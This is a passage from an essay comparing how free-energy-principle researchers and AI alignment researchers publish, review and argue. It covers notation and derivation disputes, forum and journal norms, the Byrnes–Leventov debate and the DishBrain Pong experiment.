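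The move to paths was a larger change, because it replaced the long-run probability of a state with the probability of an entire history, given where it began. The negative logarithm of that probability is the action, and the path with the least action is the one the system would take if the noise were zero throughout. In the example of the two rooms, one would now treat the corridor's temperature over the whole day as known, not just its present value. The rooms don't affect the corridor, so if they started out independent and have independent sources of noise, knowing one room's temperature as well wouldn't help predict the other's. Many boundaries do respond to what lies on either side of them, but under the 2013 rule no single part of the boundary responds directly to both inside and outside, so independence again follows under the same conditions. This largely removes the conflict between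 the two meanings of "Markov blanket".

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, argued for this change in reply to Aguilera and colleagues. He accepted their mathematics and agreed that the state-based version was unsuitable for certain simple systems. He presented his own solutions as sketches and conjectures. He also did not consider it a failing that the principle reveals little about linear systems, which he called "not interesting". He may be right about the theory, but this is unfortunate for learners, because linear systems are the easiest for a newcomer to solve by hand, and Biehl and colleagues used them for all their counterexamples.

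*Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), an editorial for a journal issue marking Friston's 65th birthday, restates the principle without attempting to derive it. It keeps η, s, a and μ, so the letters seem to have settled, but it uses μ for the peak of a belief distribution in one formula and for the internal states in the next. The connection is deliberate, since internal states are supposed to encode beliefs, but an outsider wants to check that very claim. The editorial also describes the surprise as that of the sensory states, whereas the 2013 lemma used the sensory, active and internal states together.

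The succession of versions made it hard for outsiders to know how much weight to give an objection. The 2021 critique is sound about the 2013 paper, but supporters can truthfully say that the theory has changed since. A reader who wants to know whether later work answered an objection or moved on without addressing it must follow the argument through several papers in different notations. This gives someone deciding whether to spend thirty hours on the theory a reason to wait for the next version.

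### Which difficulties better writing would remove

Lancelot Da Costa, who took part in several of these exchanges on Friston's side, did not understand the principle when he first heard of it while finishing an advanced mathematics course at Cambridge. After a year of working with Friston, he concluded that it was "a physicist's intuition that did not yet admit rigorous mathematical and physical underpinnings" (Da Costa, 2023, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, doctoral thesis). He credited Friston with considerable progress over the previous decade and devoted his doctorate to the principle's foundations.

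When a reader can't get from one line to the next, the prose may be bad, the reader may lack some mathematics, or the next line may not follow. These feel the same to the reader. Better writing would not have let anyone follow the free energy lemma as the 2013 paper stated it, because the lemma is false when read literally. But clearer writing would have exposed the problem earlier, and readers who blamed their own understanding might have questioned the lemma instead.

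A careful editor could still have removed a fair amount of the confusion by giving the two blanket conditions different names, putting brackets around the average flow, and having the 2013 paper state whether q depended on s and a. Specialists needed whole papers to sort out each of these problems. A fully worked example would have helped more than any of these fixes. Aguilera and colleagues remarked that, despite the size of the literature, few papers took a specific, well-studied system through all the required steps. An author who tried this with the heater would have found on the first page that the lemma failed.

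Consistent notation is a harder case because the theory draws on fields with different conventions. Da Costa explains in his thesis that probabilists write b for the drift of a stochastic equation, while physicists write f and call it the flow. He mostly kept each community's usage in the chapter written for it, so b means the drift in one chapter and the boundary states in another. He did his best to be consistent, but any choice would have inconvenienced some readers.

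The remaining difficulty is in the subject itself. A claim about noisy systems that influence their own surroundings requires stochastic calculus and a distinction between influence and correlation. The heater has only two interacting coordinates, yet it already takes some thought to see how a room can be warming while the average that goes with the heater's output falls. The logic and decision theory that occupied agent-foundations researchers would not have prepared them for this. Even Da Costa, who trained at Cambridge, arranged for Grigorios Pavliotis, a specialist in stochastic differential equations, to supervise his doctorate jointly with Friston.

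## Journals, forums and what each expects a reader to know

Few readers have a supervisor to tell them where to begin. Most start from a search result, a citation or a link someone sent them, so what they read first depends a good deal on how each community publishes.

### Choosing a first free-energy paper

Free-energy researchers often post a paper as a preprint, a public manuscript that no journal has yet reviewed, and then send it to a journal. The editor asks a few specialists for confidential reports, and the authors revise. Some journals also run target articles, which are long papers published with short invited commentaries. Aguilera and colleagues' critique of the average flows was a target article.

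The best-documented count of the literature comes from Knight, Cordes and Friedman (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle & Active Inference*. They searched Google Scholar for works from 1990 to 2021 that used the phrase "free energy principle" or "active inference", or that had Friston as an author, and found 2,894. This figure is too high for the theory itself because it includes Friston's many papers on brain imaging. They then studied 237 open-access papers more closely, all from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. That sample leaves out everything behind a paywall and a lot of machine learning and philosophy. The real number in 2021 was probably between the two. It must be much larger now, since the 2026 meta-analysis reported growth of about 20% a year, which makes a literature two and a half times as large in five years.

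Someone deciding whether the theory is worth their time is unlikely to read all 237 papers in Knight and colleagues' set, and the obvious shortcut is to start with the most cited. In that set, it was *Life as We Know It* (2013). Biehl and colleagues criticized the paper's derivation in detail, and Friston and others have since reformulated it more than once. Knight and colleagues warn that people may waste time on older versions of the theory, and they advise starting with the latest.

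Ranking by citations per year favours newer work. Ramstead and colleagues wrote the top paper on that list to correct a widespread misreading of two basic terms, the generative model and the variational density (the belief q in the gardener's formula). A newcomer who follows this ranking therefore starts with a correction to papers they have not read, instead of the superseded derivation at the top of the first ranking.

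Readers also face smaller obstacles. Knight and colleagues found that authors use several names for the same thing, such as "observation", "outcome" and "sensory outcome". The three researchers also report that equations commonly appear inside figures, and a text search will usually miss those. The Active Inference Institute, where all three worked, maintains a list of the field's vocabulary. The version they used had 74 core terms and 324 others.

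### Posts, votes and membership

An alignment post can go from draft to readers on LessWrong in a minute. Other users comment and vote, and the votes decide how prominently the site displays it. The site's guide for new users advises them to upvote whatever they want to see more of. A vote's weight depends on how many votes the voter has received. On comments, users can vote separately on whether they agree. A high score therefore means that established users wanted to see more of something, which doesn't require a specialist to have checked it.

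Moderators review each new user's first post or comment before it appears. They list rejected ones on a public page, without the username, so that others can check the moderators' decisions.

The Alignment Forum is more selective. According to its 2021 FAQ, the forum had about 50 to 100 members who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. The administrators were likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited about someone's work, and working on alignment professionally was not enough to get in. From August 2021, non-members could submit posts directly and wait a few days for a decision. The founders had considered journals and conferences but thought a forum with immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality" was more promising.

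Whether this is more open than academic publishing depends on what one compares. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student in machine learning reports applying for membership twice in 2020 and getting no reply. The student's co-author was already a member and posted their joint work, but the student could not answer comments on it. A moderator had suggested putting the post on LessWrong, from which moderators could promote it, but the two had declined.

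In the discussion that followed, one person pointed out that anyone can submit to a conference, whereas only members could post on the forum. Another replied that writing a LessWrong post and perhaps messaging an administrator took much less effort than submitting to a journal. I think that's right, but that an academic would still get the impression the first person described. The LessWrong route only helps people who know about it, and even one forum member had never noticed the pinned page that explained it.

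### Half a million words of background

LessWrong expects its users to share some reading, and its guide compares this to the way people at a mathematics conference assume that everyone knows calculus. The core of this reading is the Sequences, about 700 blog posts on reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, wrote between 2006 and 2009. An edited version has about 400 posts, and a shorter selection has 50. In the 2023 discussion *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator drafting a notice for rejected authors put the site's core readings at over half a million words, which would take more than 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

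In practice the requirement is looser. The guide's author tells newcomers they needn't know every idea, and in the 2023 discussion a moderator acknowledged that great scientists might have learned the same principles elsewhere. One user had read little of the Sequences at first and got on fine. A free-energy researcher would also recognize some of the material, since much of it concerns how to update probabilities on evidence. Yudkowsky once estimated that 60% of the Sequences was standard, that readers could find another 25% elsewhere if they looked hard, and that 15% was original. If those proportions apply to the whole half million words, only about 75,000 would be new to a well-read stranger, who would have no way of telling which.

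The guide asks new users to show that they know the site's earlier discussions, and sets a particularly high standard for first contributions on AI. In 2023 a moderator suggested some reading to do before writing about AI, including material on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would still want many of the same things, such as resources.

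So a free-energy researcher who wanted to tell alignment theorists about Markov blankets might read for several days first and still have a moderator reject the post. There seems to be no record of how often this has happened. The closest report of difficulty with the alignment literature comes from someone who wanted to join the field. They commented on the Alignment Forum's FAQ that in late 2021 they had taken its reading list literally and started at the top, with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency*. They found it a confusing introduction, though they later came to appreciate it, and they had not realised that there was much else to read.

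The forums publish their prerequisites, whereas readers of the 2013 free-energy paper discover that they need stochastic calculus only when they get stuck. Forum readers who get stuck can also ask for help. Eli Sennesh's answers to jamii and Paul Christiano's formula for turning utilities into probabilities both appeared in the comments under a blog post. Journals do publish clarifications, such as Ramstead and Sakthivadivel's note on the misleading bold η, but editors invite specialists to write them. A newcomer who can't follow a step has nowhere in the journal to ask.

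### How long an answer takes

Aguilera and colleagues' critique dates from 2021, and the commentaries on it from 2022. Steven Byrnes criticized the free-energy principle on the forum in 2023, and Roman Leventov had replied by the end of March, so that exchange took less than three months. The forum's founders had hoped that discussion there would be faster than in journals.

Journals and forums differ less when researchers argue through preprints. Friston, Da Costa and Parr answered the first version of Biehl and colleagues' critique in 2020, and the critics took the reply into account in the final version, published in 2021. Byrnes could similarly revise his forum post, and he added a new objection to it in December 2024.

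Who replies to a criticism matters as much as how quickly they reply. Friston himself replied to Biehl and colleagues, and conceded that the early papers had left out a condition. Byrnes got a quick reply from Leventov, who was already reading the forums. Leventov knew the theory well and was frank about its weak points, but he could not concede anything on its behalf. An alignment theorist who wants Friston's own answer would probably do better to write a paper.

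### Turning a post into a paper

Some alignment researchers have urged their colleagues to put their best posts on arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers share preprints. They argue that this would bring readers and criticism from outside the community, and that citations would then attract more readers. Submitting a post that already looks like a research article might take less than an hour, and a mathematician with 28 papers on the server said that each submission usually took under 15 minutes.

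One researcher submitted a PDF printout of a post about how neural networks learn, and arXiv's moderators rejected it as a blog post. They then rejected a properly typeset version too. ArXiv also rejected Byrnes's long introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, which he had paid someone to convert from a series of posts. The moderators gave no reason, but the formatting, the casual tone or the unusual mix of subjects could each have counted against it. Byrnes put it on OSF, another repository, so a reader who searches only arXiv for work on brains and AI will miss it, for reasons that may have little to do with its quality.

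The most exact figure for the time needed to turn a post into a paper comes from a post about why people work on agent foundations. Its author guessed that the original had taken less than 20 hours to write, not counting earlier thinking. Converting it into a paper took 89 logged hours, and a co-author added between 20 and 60 more and put the total at close to 150. According to the co-author, adding figures and citations improved the work, but adopting a more scholarly style and adjusting the margins did not. The paper had been on arXiv since the previous year and had no recorded citations. The same co-author had earlier spent time helping to expand a post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. That expansion had taken about a hundred hours, and other papers had cited the result more than fifty times.

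When the benefits are this uneven, it can be sensible not to turn a post into a paper. An academic machine-learning researcher nevertheless complained that few people outside universities and the big laboratories were willing to do it. When the researcher asked several of them to publish, they replied that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach, that they did not know how to write such papers, and finally that nobody had the time. The researcher concluded that funders might have to insist, and also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing protects people from competitors, because anyone interested in the topic has to come and talk to them.

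Critics of this last idea answered that a stranger need only follow a link, and that free web pages are easier to access than paywalled journals. They had a good point about access, though a page anyone can open may still require half a million words of background reading to appreciate. One critic had worked full-time on both AI safety and neuroscience for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on this work. The critic was confident that more neuroscientists knew this person's ideas than if the same effort had gone into papers. The critic had also read other people's articles closely and written to the authors, some of whom remarked that nobody else outside their own circle and the referees seemed to have read the article in detail.

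Another participant, who wrote for both kinds of venue, replied that few people are so energetic. This participant found that reviewed work demanded clearer thinking, and worried that forum authors often repeat research they have never heard of. johnswentworth, for example, rediscovered a relation that Friston and colleagues had already published. A commenter on the forum recognised it for free. A referee who knew active inference would have too, but an ordinary machine-learning referee might not have.

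One participant thought of making the conversion somebody's job, since a specialist could do it with less effort than each author separately. That has since become harder on arXiv. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv's operators announced a limit of two papers a month for each submitter, which they called a stopgap in response to AI. The limit will rarely affect an author who spends a hundred hours on a conversion, but a specialist could submit only 24 papers a year.

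### A philosopher who read both

Wolfgang Schwarz, the decision theorist who wrote Wo's Weblog, tried to read both literatures and recorded how each attempt went. He began his 2013 post on free energy by complaining that Friston "isn't very good at explaining what exactly the theory says", and he had to supply one of the theory's central connections himself. He suggested that how often organisms of a given kind are in each possible state might serve both as the target of action and as the starting point for perception, which would explain how Friston could treat the two as minimising the same thing. Schwarz introduced this step with "maybe" and ended his account with "as far as I can tell", though he went on to argue that the theory was implausible. Commenters discussed the name "free energy" and the dark room between 2015 and 2019, but none of them told him whether he had reconstructed the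 theory correctly.

Five years later, a philosophy journal asked Schwarz to referee a MIRI paper, Yudkowsky and Soares's account of functional decision theory (FDT). He published the substance of his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* because the authors were well known outside academia. He wrote that he had always struggled with Yudkowsky's work on the subject, although he admired many of his blog posts. He expected a philosophy paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, describe earlier work accurately and argue coherently. He thought this one met only the first of these standards.

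Schwarz's main complaint about clarity concerned the definition of functional decision theory (FDT). Suppose a very reliable predictor sets out two transparent boxes for someone. The left one holds $1,000. The right one holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The person sees that the right box is empty. Taking it alone would get them nothing and taking both would get them $1,000, so standard causal decision theory recommends taking both. Under FDT, as Schwarz understood it, they ask what would be the case if FDT recommended each choice. If it recommended taking only the right box, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and put $1 million there, so they should take only that box, even though they can see it is empty.

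For much of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to Schwarz to confuse what would happen if a person made a choice with what would happen if functional decision theory (FDT) recommended it. They suggested that a person who took only the right-hand box would get the million, which in ordinary English is false if the person can see that the box is empty. In other passages they wrote about what would happen if FDT recommended the choice, and some of their examples made sense only when read that way. Schwarz proposed that they drop every claim about what would happen if the person acted, and define the value of a choice by supposing that FDT recommends it. This would have removed his complaint without changing the theory, so the problem was in how the paper explained it.

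Schwarz had another objection, which rewriting would not have fixed. FDT's recommendation in a given problem is a mathematical fact, so supposing that FDT recommends something else is like supposing that there is a largest prime number. Such a supposition leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that the box is full and that it is empty. Schwarz knew of no good way to reason from an impossible premise as FDT requires, and Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves called this an open question. Schwarz also thought that the theory's advice was often absurd, for instance that a person should refuse to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, but he said that this was no reason to reject a paper.

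Schwarz recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions. The paper had already been through one round, and the editors turned it down. He said the main reason was that the presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", and that the authors' being outsiders had nothing to do with it. He was explaining other people's decision, and the top philosophy journals rejected more than 95% of submissions at the time. Still, he had little reason to invent an excuse for the rejection, since he had recommended giving the paper another chance.

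Publishing in a journal rather than on a forum does not guarantee that outsiders will find a paper clear. The Friston papers that Schwarz found hard to read had all passed peer review, some at leading journals. Their referees were probably closer to the subject and could fill in what Schwarz had to guess. Peer review helps outsiders most when one of the referees is an outsider, as Schwarz partly was when refereeing for MIRI.

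Discussion of his report then moved slowly between the two communities. A LessWrong user called dxu answered it in the site's open thread for January 2019. More than a year later, in May 2020, a visitor to Schwarz's blog told him about this reply and copied out parts of it. Schwarz responded the same day that dxu had misunderstood him. *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a full-length forum post, calls some of his criticism unfair and some of it plain wrong. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, another forum post, describes a long-running split between many LessWrong readers, who took the theory very seriously, and academic decision theorists, who did not. The post could point to only one public discussion of the theory by an academic.

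### The ILIAD proceedings and the Alignment Journal

For some time, alignment researchers have wanted something between a forum and a journal. *Review AI Alignment posts* reported that many people in the field wanted more of a review process but hesitated to set up anything official, because such a young field has few shared standards for review.

ILIAD, an alignment conference with about 120 participants, met in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024. The first issue of its proceedings, with nine workshop papers, came out about eight months later. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel called this delay "silly" and set a target of two months for the second issue. They had randomly assigned each submitter two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They were still satisfied with the quality of the papers. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions,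 but they received enough.

For the second conference, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also paid one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a short public assessment to print beside the authors' summary. They expected arguments over the wording but had very few. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow with their follow-up responses after the conference.

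The Alignment Journal, which Riedel is launching with Dan MacKinlay, builds on this trial. Its founders plan to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 a paper. Under one possible scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if submitted a week early. An excellent review of the same paper would earn $1,500 if submitted two weeks early and if the reviewer also wrote the reviewer abstract. The founders acknowledge that payment could look odd to other academics, could cause disputes over which reviews count as excellent, and wouldn't help reviewers who can't accept it because of their employer or visa.

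The reviewer abstract is the feature most relevant to readers from another field. It is supposed to cover a paper's weaknesses, its relation to earlier work and which readers would find it worthwhile. Readers of the 2013 free-energy paper could have learned from such an abstract that they would need stochastic calculus, and perhaps that it was unclear whether the belief q depended on the boundary. Journals normally keep such observations in confidential reports, and Schwarz's public report was an exception. But the new journal will publish these abstracts only for papers it accepts, so readers of a rejected paper like Yudkowsky and Soares's would still have no referee's assessment unless the referee posted one on a blog.

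By early September 2026 the journal had appointed its editors and was inviting selected authors to submit, with plans to open to everyone in October. Vanessa Kosoy, a senior editor, and Christiano, who is on the advisory board, were among the people who tried to make sense of active inference in 2018. Another senior editor, Andrew Saxe, is a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London, where Friston works.

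The Alignment Journal requires papers to be on arXiv or a similar server already, with exceptions for kinds of paper that the appropriate server does not accept. Most forum authors will therefore have to convert their posts into papers before submitting them. The journal does not require new results. Its editors will accept work that translates or synthesises existing ideas, and they encourage counterexamples and accounts of failed attempts at formalisation. A careful comparison of expected free energy with expected utility, or a critique like Biehl and colleagues', could qualify if it also improved the understanding of AI.

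Of these venues, only the forums have clearly published work on active inference. The posts by Alexander, Byrnes and johnswentworth are on LessWrong, as is the 2025 defence of "prediction". Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel do not mention the subject in their account of the first ILIAD proceedings. Riedel also told a prospective author that they generally wanted to avoid papers that good existing journals would take, which might rule out much of the free-energy literature, because neuroscience journals already publish it. The Alignment Journal's list of welcome topics includes agent foundations, information theory and stochastic dynamics, but not active inference by name. Its editors are unlikely to review cognitive science or mathematical psychology for now. An active-inference paper about agents in general would therefore have a better chance there than one about the brain, the kind most free-energy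 researchers have been trained to write.

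## What each community accepts as a good argument

In their 2025 post on the ILIAD proceedings, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel listed complaints that academics and alignment researchers have about each other. Some academics find alignment work sloppy or unsophisticated. They say alignment researchers neglect earlier literature and so reinvent it, don't engage with the strongest criticism, and lapse into hubris. Some alignment researchers find academic work unacceptably slow, and think academics are unwilling to confront the hard problems, care too much about credentials, can't abandon failed approaches, and are reluctant to criticise misleading work in public.

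The two organisers saw substantial truth in many of these complaints but thought them often misdirected. They gave no examples and were writing about academia as a whole, not FEP researchers. The cases already described only partly fit the lists. johnswentworth did rederive a relation that Friston and colleagues had published years earlier. But Biehl and colleagues, and later Aguilera and colleagues, criticised the FEP's central derivation in journals, in detail and by name.

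The discussion of Steven Byrnes's *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* is more informative than either list, because participants argued about standards as well as the theory. They disagreed about when a theory deserves attention, what a critic must have read, and how far to trust a published experiment.

### What earns a reader's time

Byrnes's case for ignoring the FEP goes roughly like this:

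1. The FEP is an unfalsifiable tautology, as its proponents accept. It holds by definition of anything that maintains its bodily integrity.
2. Whatever follows from the FEP also follows from the premises that prove the FEP.
3. So nobody needs to mention the FEP to reach any of its consequences.
4. A tautology is still worth learning if it makes concrete conclusions easier to reach.
5. Byrnes has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that was not easier to discuss without the FEP.

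He concludes that he may leave it alone until someone shows him such a claim.

The first three steps apply to any theorem, and Byrnes says as much about Fermat's Last Theorem. His example of a tautology worth knowing is Noether's theorem, which states that every symmetry in the laws of physics comes with a conserved quantity. A physicist could prove without it that a molecule in empty space keeps its angular momentum, but the proof would be no shorter than proving Noether's theorem first. Byrnes puts the FEP at the other extreme, with mathematical trivia such as 2,592 = 2⁵ × 9², which nobody meets unless they go looking for it.

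The argument therefore depends entirely on its fifth step, which reports Byrnes's own experience. He qualifies it with "from my perspective", and one good counterexample would refute it.

Some commenters accepted Byrnes's test but disputed the result. One pointed out that Hamiltonian mechanics, a reformulation of classical mechanics in terms of positions and momenta, is also nearly a tautology, applies to both atoms and stars, and makes some simple problems harder. Byrnes answered that it passes the test, because a friend who refused to learn it would keep running into it when doing quantum mechanics or working out which quantities a system conserves. Roman Leventov, the FEP's main defender in the discussion, noted that Maxwell Ramstead and other FEP researchers compare their principle to Noether's theorem. They treat both as mathematical structures from which scientists build theories of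 particular systems, which can then be tested by experiment. So the two sides largely agreed about what kind of thing the FEP is but disagreed about whether it had been useful yet.

Byrnes had also argued that a principle that applies equally well to bacteria and human brains is probably a bad starting point for understanding brains. A commenter objected that the laws of physics also apply to both. Byrnes conceded that his line had been "a bit of a cheap shot", but he thought the laws of physics rule out much more than the principle does. Together with the initial conditions, they determine what happens next, whereas knowing that a thing maintains itself is not enough to work out whether it explores its surroundings or turns on the light in a dark room.

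The difference matters when someone wants to learn from an observation. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a lizard learns where warm spots are. A learner would return to a new spot 90% of the time, and a non-learner 30% of the time. If the lizard returns, the biologist's estimate rises to 75%. The FEP applies to both kinds of lizard, so the biologist has to get the 90% and 30% from somewhere else.

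Other replies rejected the test. Leventov valued the FEP for its generality. Nobody knows what design the first human-level AI will have, he argued, so people planning for its safety need a vocabulary that fits any design. In active inference, for instance, a goal is a belief about the future, a definition that fits a language model as easily as a reinforcement learner. At least one commenter said this vocabulary made goals more confusing, and asked why a goal shouldn't simply be a utility function.

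Jeff Beck, another commenter, thought the programme's purpose was to define terms such as "agent" and "belief" consistently with physics. He compared it to set theory in the nineteenth century. Mathematicians had thought it obvious that any property defines a set, and discovered that this leads to contradictions only when they tried to formalise the theory. The everyday notion of a belief might have a similar problem. Beck also thought that reinforcement learning defines an agent poorly, because a wrong prediction of its behaviour could mean that the modeller had misjudged either its beliefs or its rewards. The two gardeners who behave alike for different reasons are an example. He wrote that the FEP instead defines an agent by the statistics of its boundary. He allowed that this "doesn't quite work for very technical reasons" and that the presentation needed much improvement, but he knew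 of no competitor.

Byrnes replied that definitions and algorithms are different subjects. If he understood a robot's algorithm well enough, he said, he could answer any question about what it would do without deciding what it "believes". He would be interested in a definition that counted him as an agent and excluded rocks and flames, but he would first try to restate it without the FEP, and would see a reason to use the principle only if that proved impossible or pointlessly convoluted. Beck had asked whether a mind ends at the skull, the fingertips or the things on one's desk, and thought the difficulty of answering showed that a definition was needed. Byrnes concluded instead that the boundary is arbitrary and not worth arguing about.

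Clearer writing would not settle this disagreement, because Byrnes restated Beck's point about boundaries accurately and still drew the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is also not between two communities, since the agent-foundations researchers at MIRI wanted mathematical definitions of agents too. Byrnes said he found such work sometimes slightly helpful, but not central to making AI safe. A good deal of alignment theory would also do poorly by his test.

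Another commenter had a problem that better writing could have solved. They had spent a good deal of time on the FEP's primary sources, trying to grasp the mathematics, but had found nothing comparable to the statement and proof of Noether's theorem given in textbooks and in the paper that introduced it. One paper with a promising title contained very little mathematics and stated in words that a system's changeable quantities "will change to minimise free energy". The commenter asked whether anyone had written a textbook account and, if the FEP was not a theorem, what could be unfalsifiable without being a mathematical truth.

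Nobody seems to have answered. Specialists had found errors in the 2013 derivation, so a complete proof may have been too much to ask for. But even a statement of the assumptions and conclusion that noted what remained unproved would have told this reader what to assess. The errors also matter for Byrnes's first step, because by calling the FEP a tautology he treats it as already proved, and some of its academic critics would not accept that.

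Byrnes had read several books on the subject himself, but his test might well stop his readers from doing the same. Someone who accepts the argument has a reason not to open the first paper, and will then never come across the example that would refute the fifth step.

### Toy cases and citations

Byrnes relies heavily on imagined devices and on his own experience. He says he once designed an unusually complicated control system by thinking about feedback in the ordinary way, and that active inference would not have helped. Leventov called Byrnes's section on prediction "bad philosophy" and said that a critic of the FEP should know what its theorists and philosophers have written. He said he generally pays attention to philosophical writing on AI safety if it cites sources and shows some acquaintance with analytic philosophy.

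Another commenter judged posts in almost the opposite way, and could not remember the philosophical sources cited on LessWrong ever mattering. Posts there usually set out the argument itself. This commenter also took clear writing as a sign that the writer probably understood the subject, and found Byrnes easy to understand but active-inference researchers hard to follow.

How much reading a critic needs depends on the claim. A critic can refute the claim that the FEP implies that organisms learn by imagining one organism that maintains itself without learning, and doesn't need to cite anything. Academic critics also argue by counterexample. Biehl and colleagues disproved the free energy lemma with a system of four coordinates. But Byrnes also made claims about what the FEP literature contains, which a thought experiment can't support. He said that the literature sometimes does a poor job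 of separating what an animal learns in its lifetime from what its species acquired by evolution. His evidence was a complaint in his notes on a book by Mark Solms, and he acknowledged that he hadn't kept track of how often he had seen the problem. Leventov partly agreed, replying that good work on evolutionary learning under the FEP had begun to appear only the year before.

Leventov admitted that he scarcely understood the papers on mental representation he had recommended to Byrnes, and that he had no opinion on the question. Citing them showed that others had discussed it, but didn't identify Byrnes's mistake.

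These habits caused at least one misreading. Byrnes had asked readers to suppose that a lizard regulates its temperature with a reinforcement learning algorithm in its brain, and claimed that one should then describe the lizard as a reinforcement learner. Leventov objected that "imposing" such an algorithm on a lizard was no more justified than imposing active inference, and that scientists should find out which predicts the animal's behaviour better. That objection would be sensible for a real lizard, but Byrnes explained that he had meant his supposition literally. In his example, someone who looked inside the brain would find neurons carrying out every step of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, just as in the textbook.

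Leventov replied that he had "mentally skipped" that part. He now agreed that the description in terms of the algorithm was more precise, and argued instead that active inference supplies useful concepts at a higher level. In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the example to name PPO and say that he meant it literally. The original wording was clear enough to anyone who expected a thought experiment, but Leventov expected a hypothesis about animals.

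Much of the apparent disagreement between Leventov and Byrnes about thermostats came from reading the example as a claim about more complex systems. Leventov first defended active inference by saying that control theory is too limited for brains and large neural networks. Byrnes, who had not proposed a control theory of the brain, then asked him about a thermostat wired to a heater with nothing else attached. Leventov agreed that active inference is an unhelpful way to think about that system, but denied that it would be incorrect, since he regards active inference as a mathematical generalisation that includes simple feedback control.

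People also disagree about whether critics must engage with the literature, and this affects what others go on to read. The commenter who valued clarity was willing to let a few wrong ideas about the FEP circulate on LessWrong if that meant more people learned that the theory was bad. In the commenter's view, FEP researchers could correct the errors if they became a problem. But few FEP researchers were on LessWrong to correct them, and people who had already heard that the theory was bad had little reason to check.

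### Cultured neurons and Pong

The sharpest dispute about evidence concerned an experiment called DishBrain. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) grew brain cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes, and connected them to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. Stimulation at eight electrodes represented the ball's position, and the cells' activity in other areas moved the paddle up or down.

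Kagan and colleagues, including Friston, based the training on a prediction they drew from active inference. The prediction, as Kagan described it to Scientific American, is that neurons tend to repeat activity that makes their environment predictable. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same pulses at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received unpredictable stimulation at 5 Hz for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

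Kagan and colleagues compared 239 sessions with living cultures to 160 control sessions. The controls were chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and simulations in which random noise moved the paddle. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved between the first five minutes and the next fifteen. In that later period, both the mouse and the human cells had longer rallies than every control group. The human cells had started out worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. In a second experiment, cultures improved over time when a miss led to unpredictable stimulation, but not when it led to silence or when the ball just bounced and carried on.

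Leventov answered Byrnes's fifth step by citing DishBrain, a result he thought would be hard to make sense of without active inference. Neuroscientists can explain a whole brain by its regions and pathways, but a flat layer of cells has none. He saw two other options, which were to use an abstract theory of agents or to simulate every connection. He said researchers had not managed such a simulation even for a worm with 302 neurons.

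A commenter then looked at the paper's figures and videos. The average rally was about one hit, and the paddle seemed to fill almost half the screen. If each ball has a probability p of meeting the paddle, the average number of hits before a miss is p / (1 − p), which is one when p is a half. Raising the average from 1 to 1.2 would only require p to rise from 50% to about 55%, so the cultures might have learned very little. The commenter wrote that the paper, taken at face value, looked like "statistical spin", but that Leventov had presumably checked it and found it sound, since he had cited it.

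Leventov had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract and "just deferred to the results". He also linked to the published correspondence about it, which he had not read, and remarked that the critics did not appear to allege a statistical failure. The commenter said the study might be a hoax, objected to being asked to put effort into something Leventov had not examined, and was unsure about reading more of his reply until he removed such material.

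The commenter's estimate was a useful check on the size of the effect, but it does not account for the result, because the controls faced the same game and did not improve. But the paper's very small p-values show only that the improvement was unlikely to be luck, and even a tiny improvement can produce such values if there are enough sessions. The 239 sessions also came from just 20 cultures, so they are weaker evidence than sessions from 239 separate cultures.

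Byrnes trusted the paper much less than Leventov did. When another reader later asked him about it, he said he believed that the neurons had not learned Pong and that the researchers had used p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result) and cherry-picking to make it look as if the neurons had. He cited complaints by himself and two other people, and a "more effortful and official-looking" criticism in a journal.

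The criticism was a letter by Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. The reader told Byrnes that the letter was about the use of words like "sentience" and "intelligence" and did not analyse the experiment at all. Byrnes agreed at once ("Ah, true, thanks"). The published reply to the letter fits this description, since it defends the terminology, the publicity and the citations and does not address p-hacking. So Byrnes, too, had cited an academic paper for something it did not show. His accusation then rested on informal comments. Kagan and colleagues did adjust their set-up over three pilot studies, which gave them choices to make, but that is not evidence that they chose dishonestly.

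Some neuroscientists accepted the basic finding of the study in which human and mouse neurons learned to play Pong. In an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre, Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh said the networks had changed their firing patterns to respond to the virtual ball.

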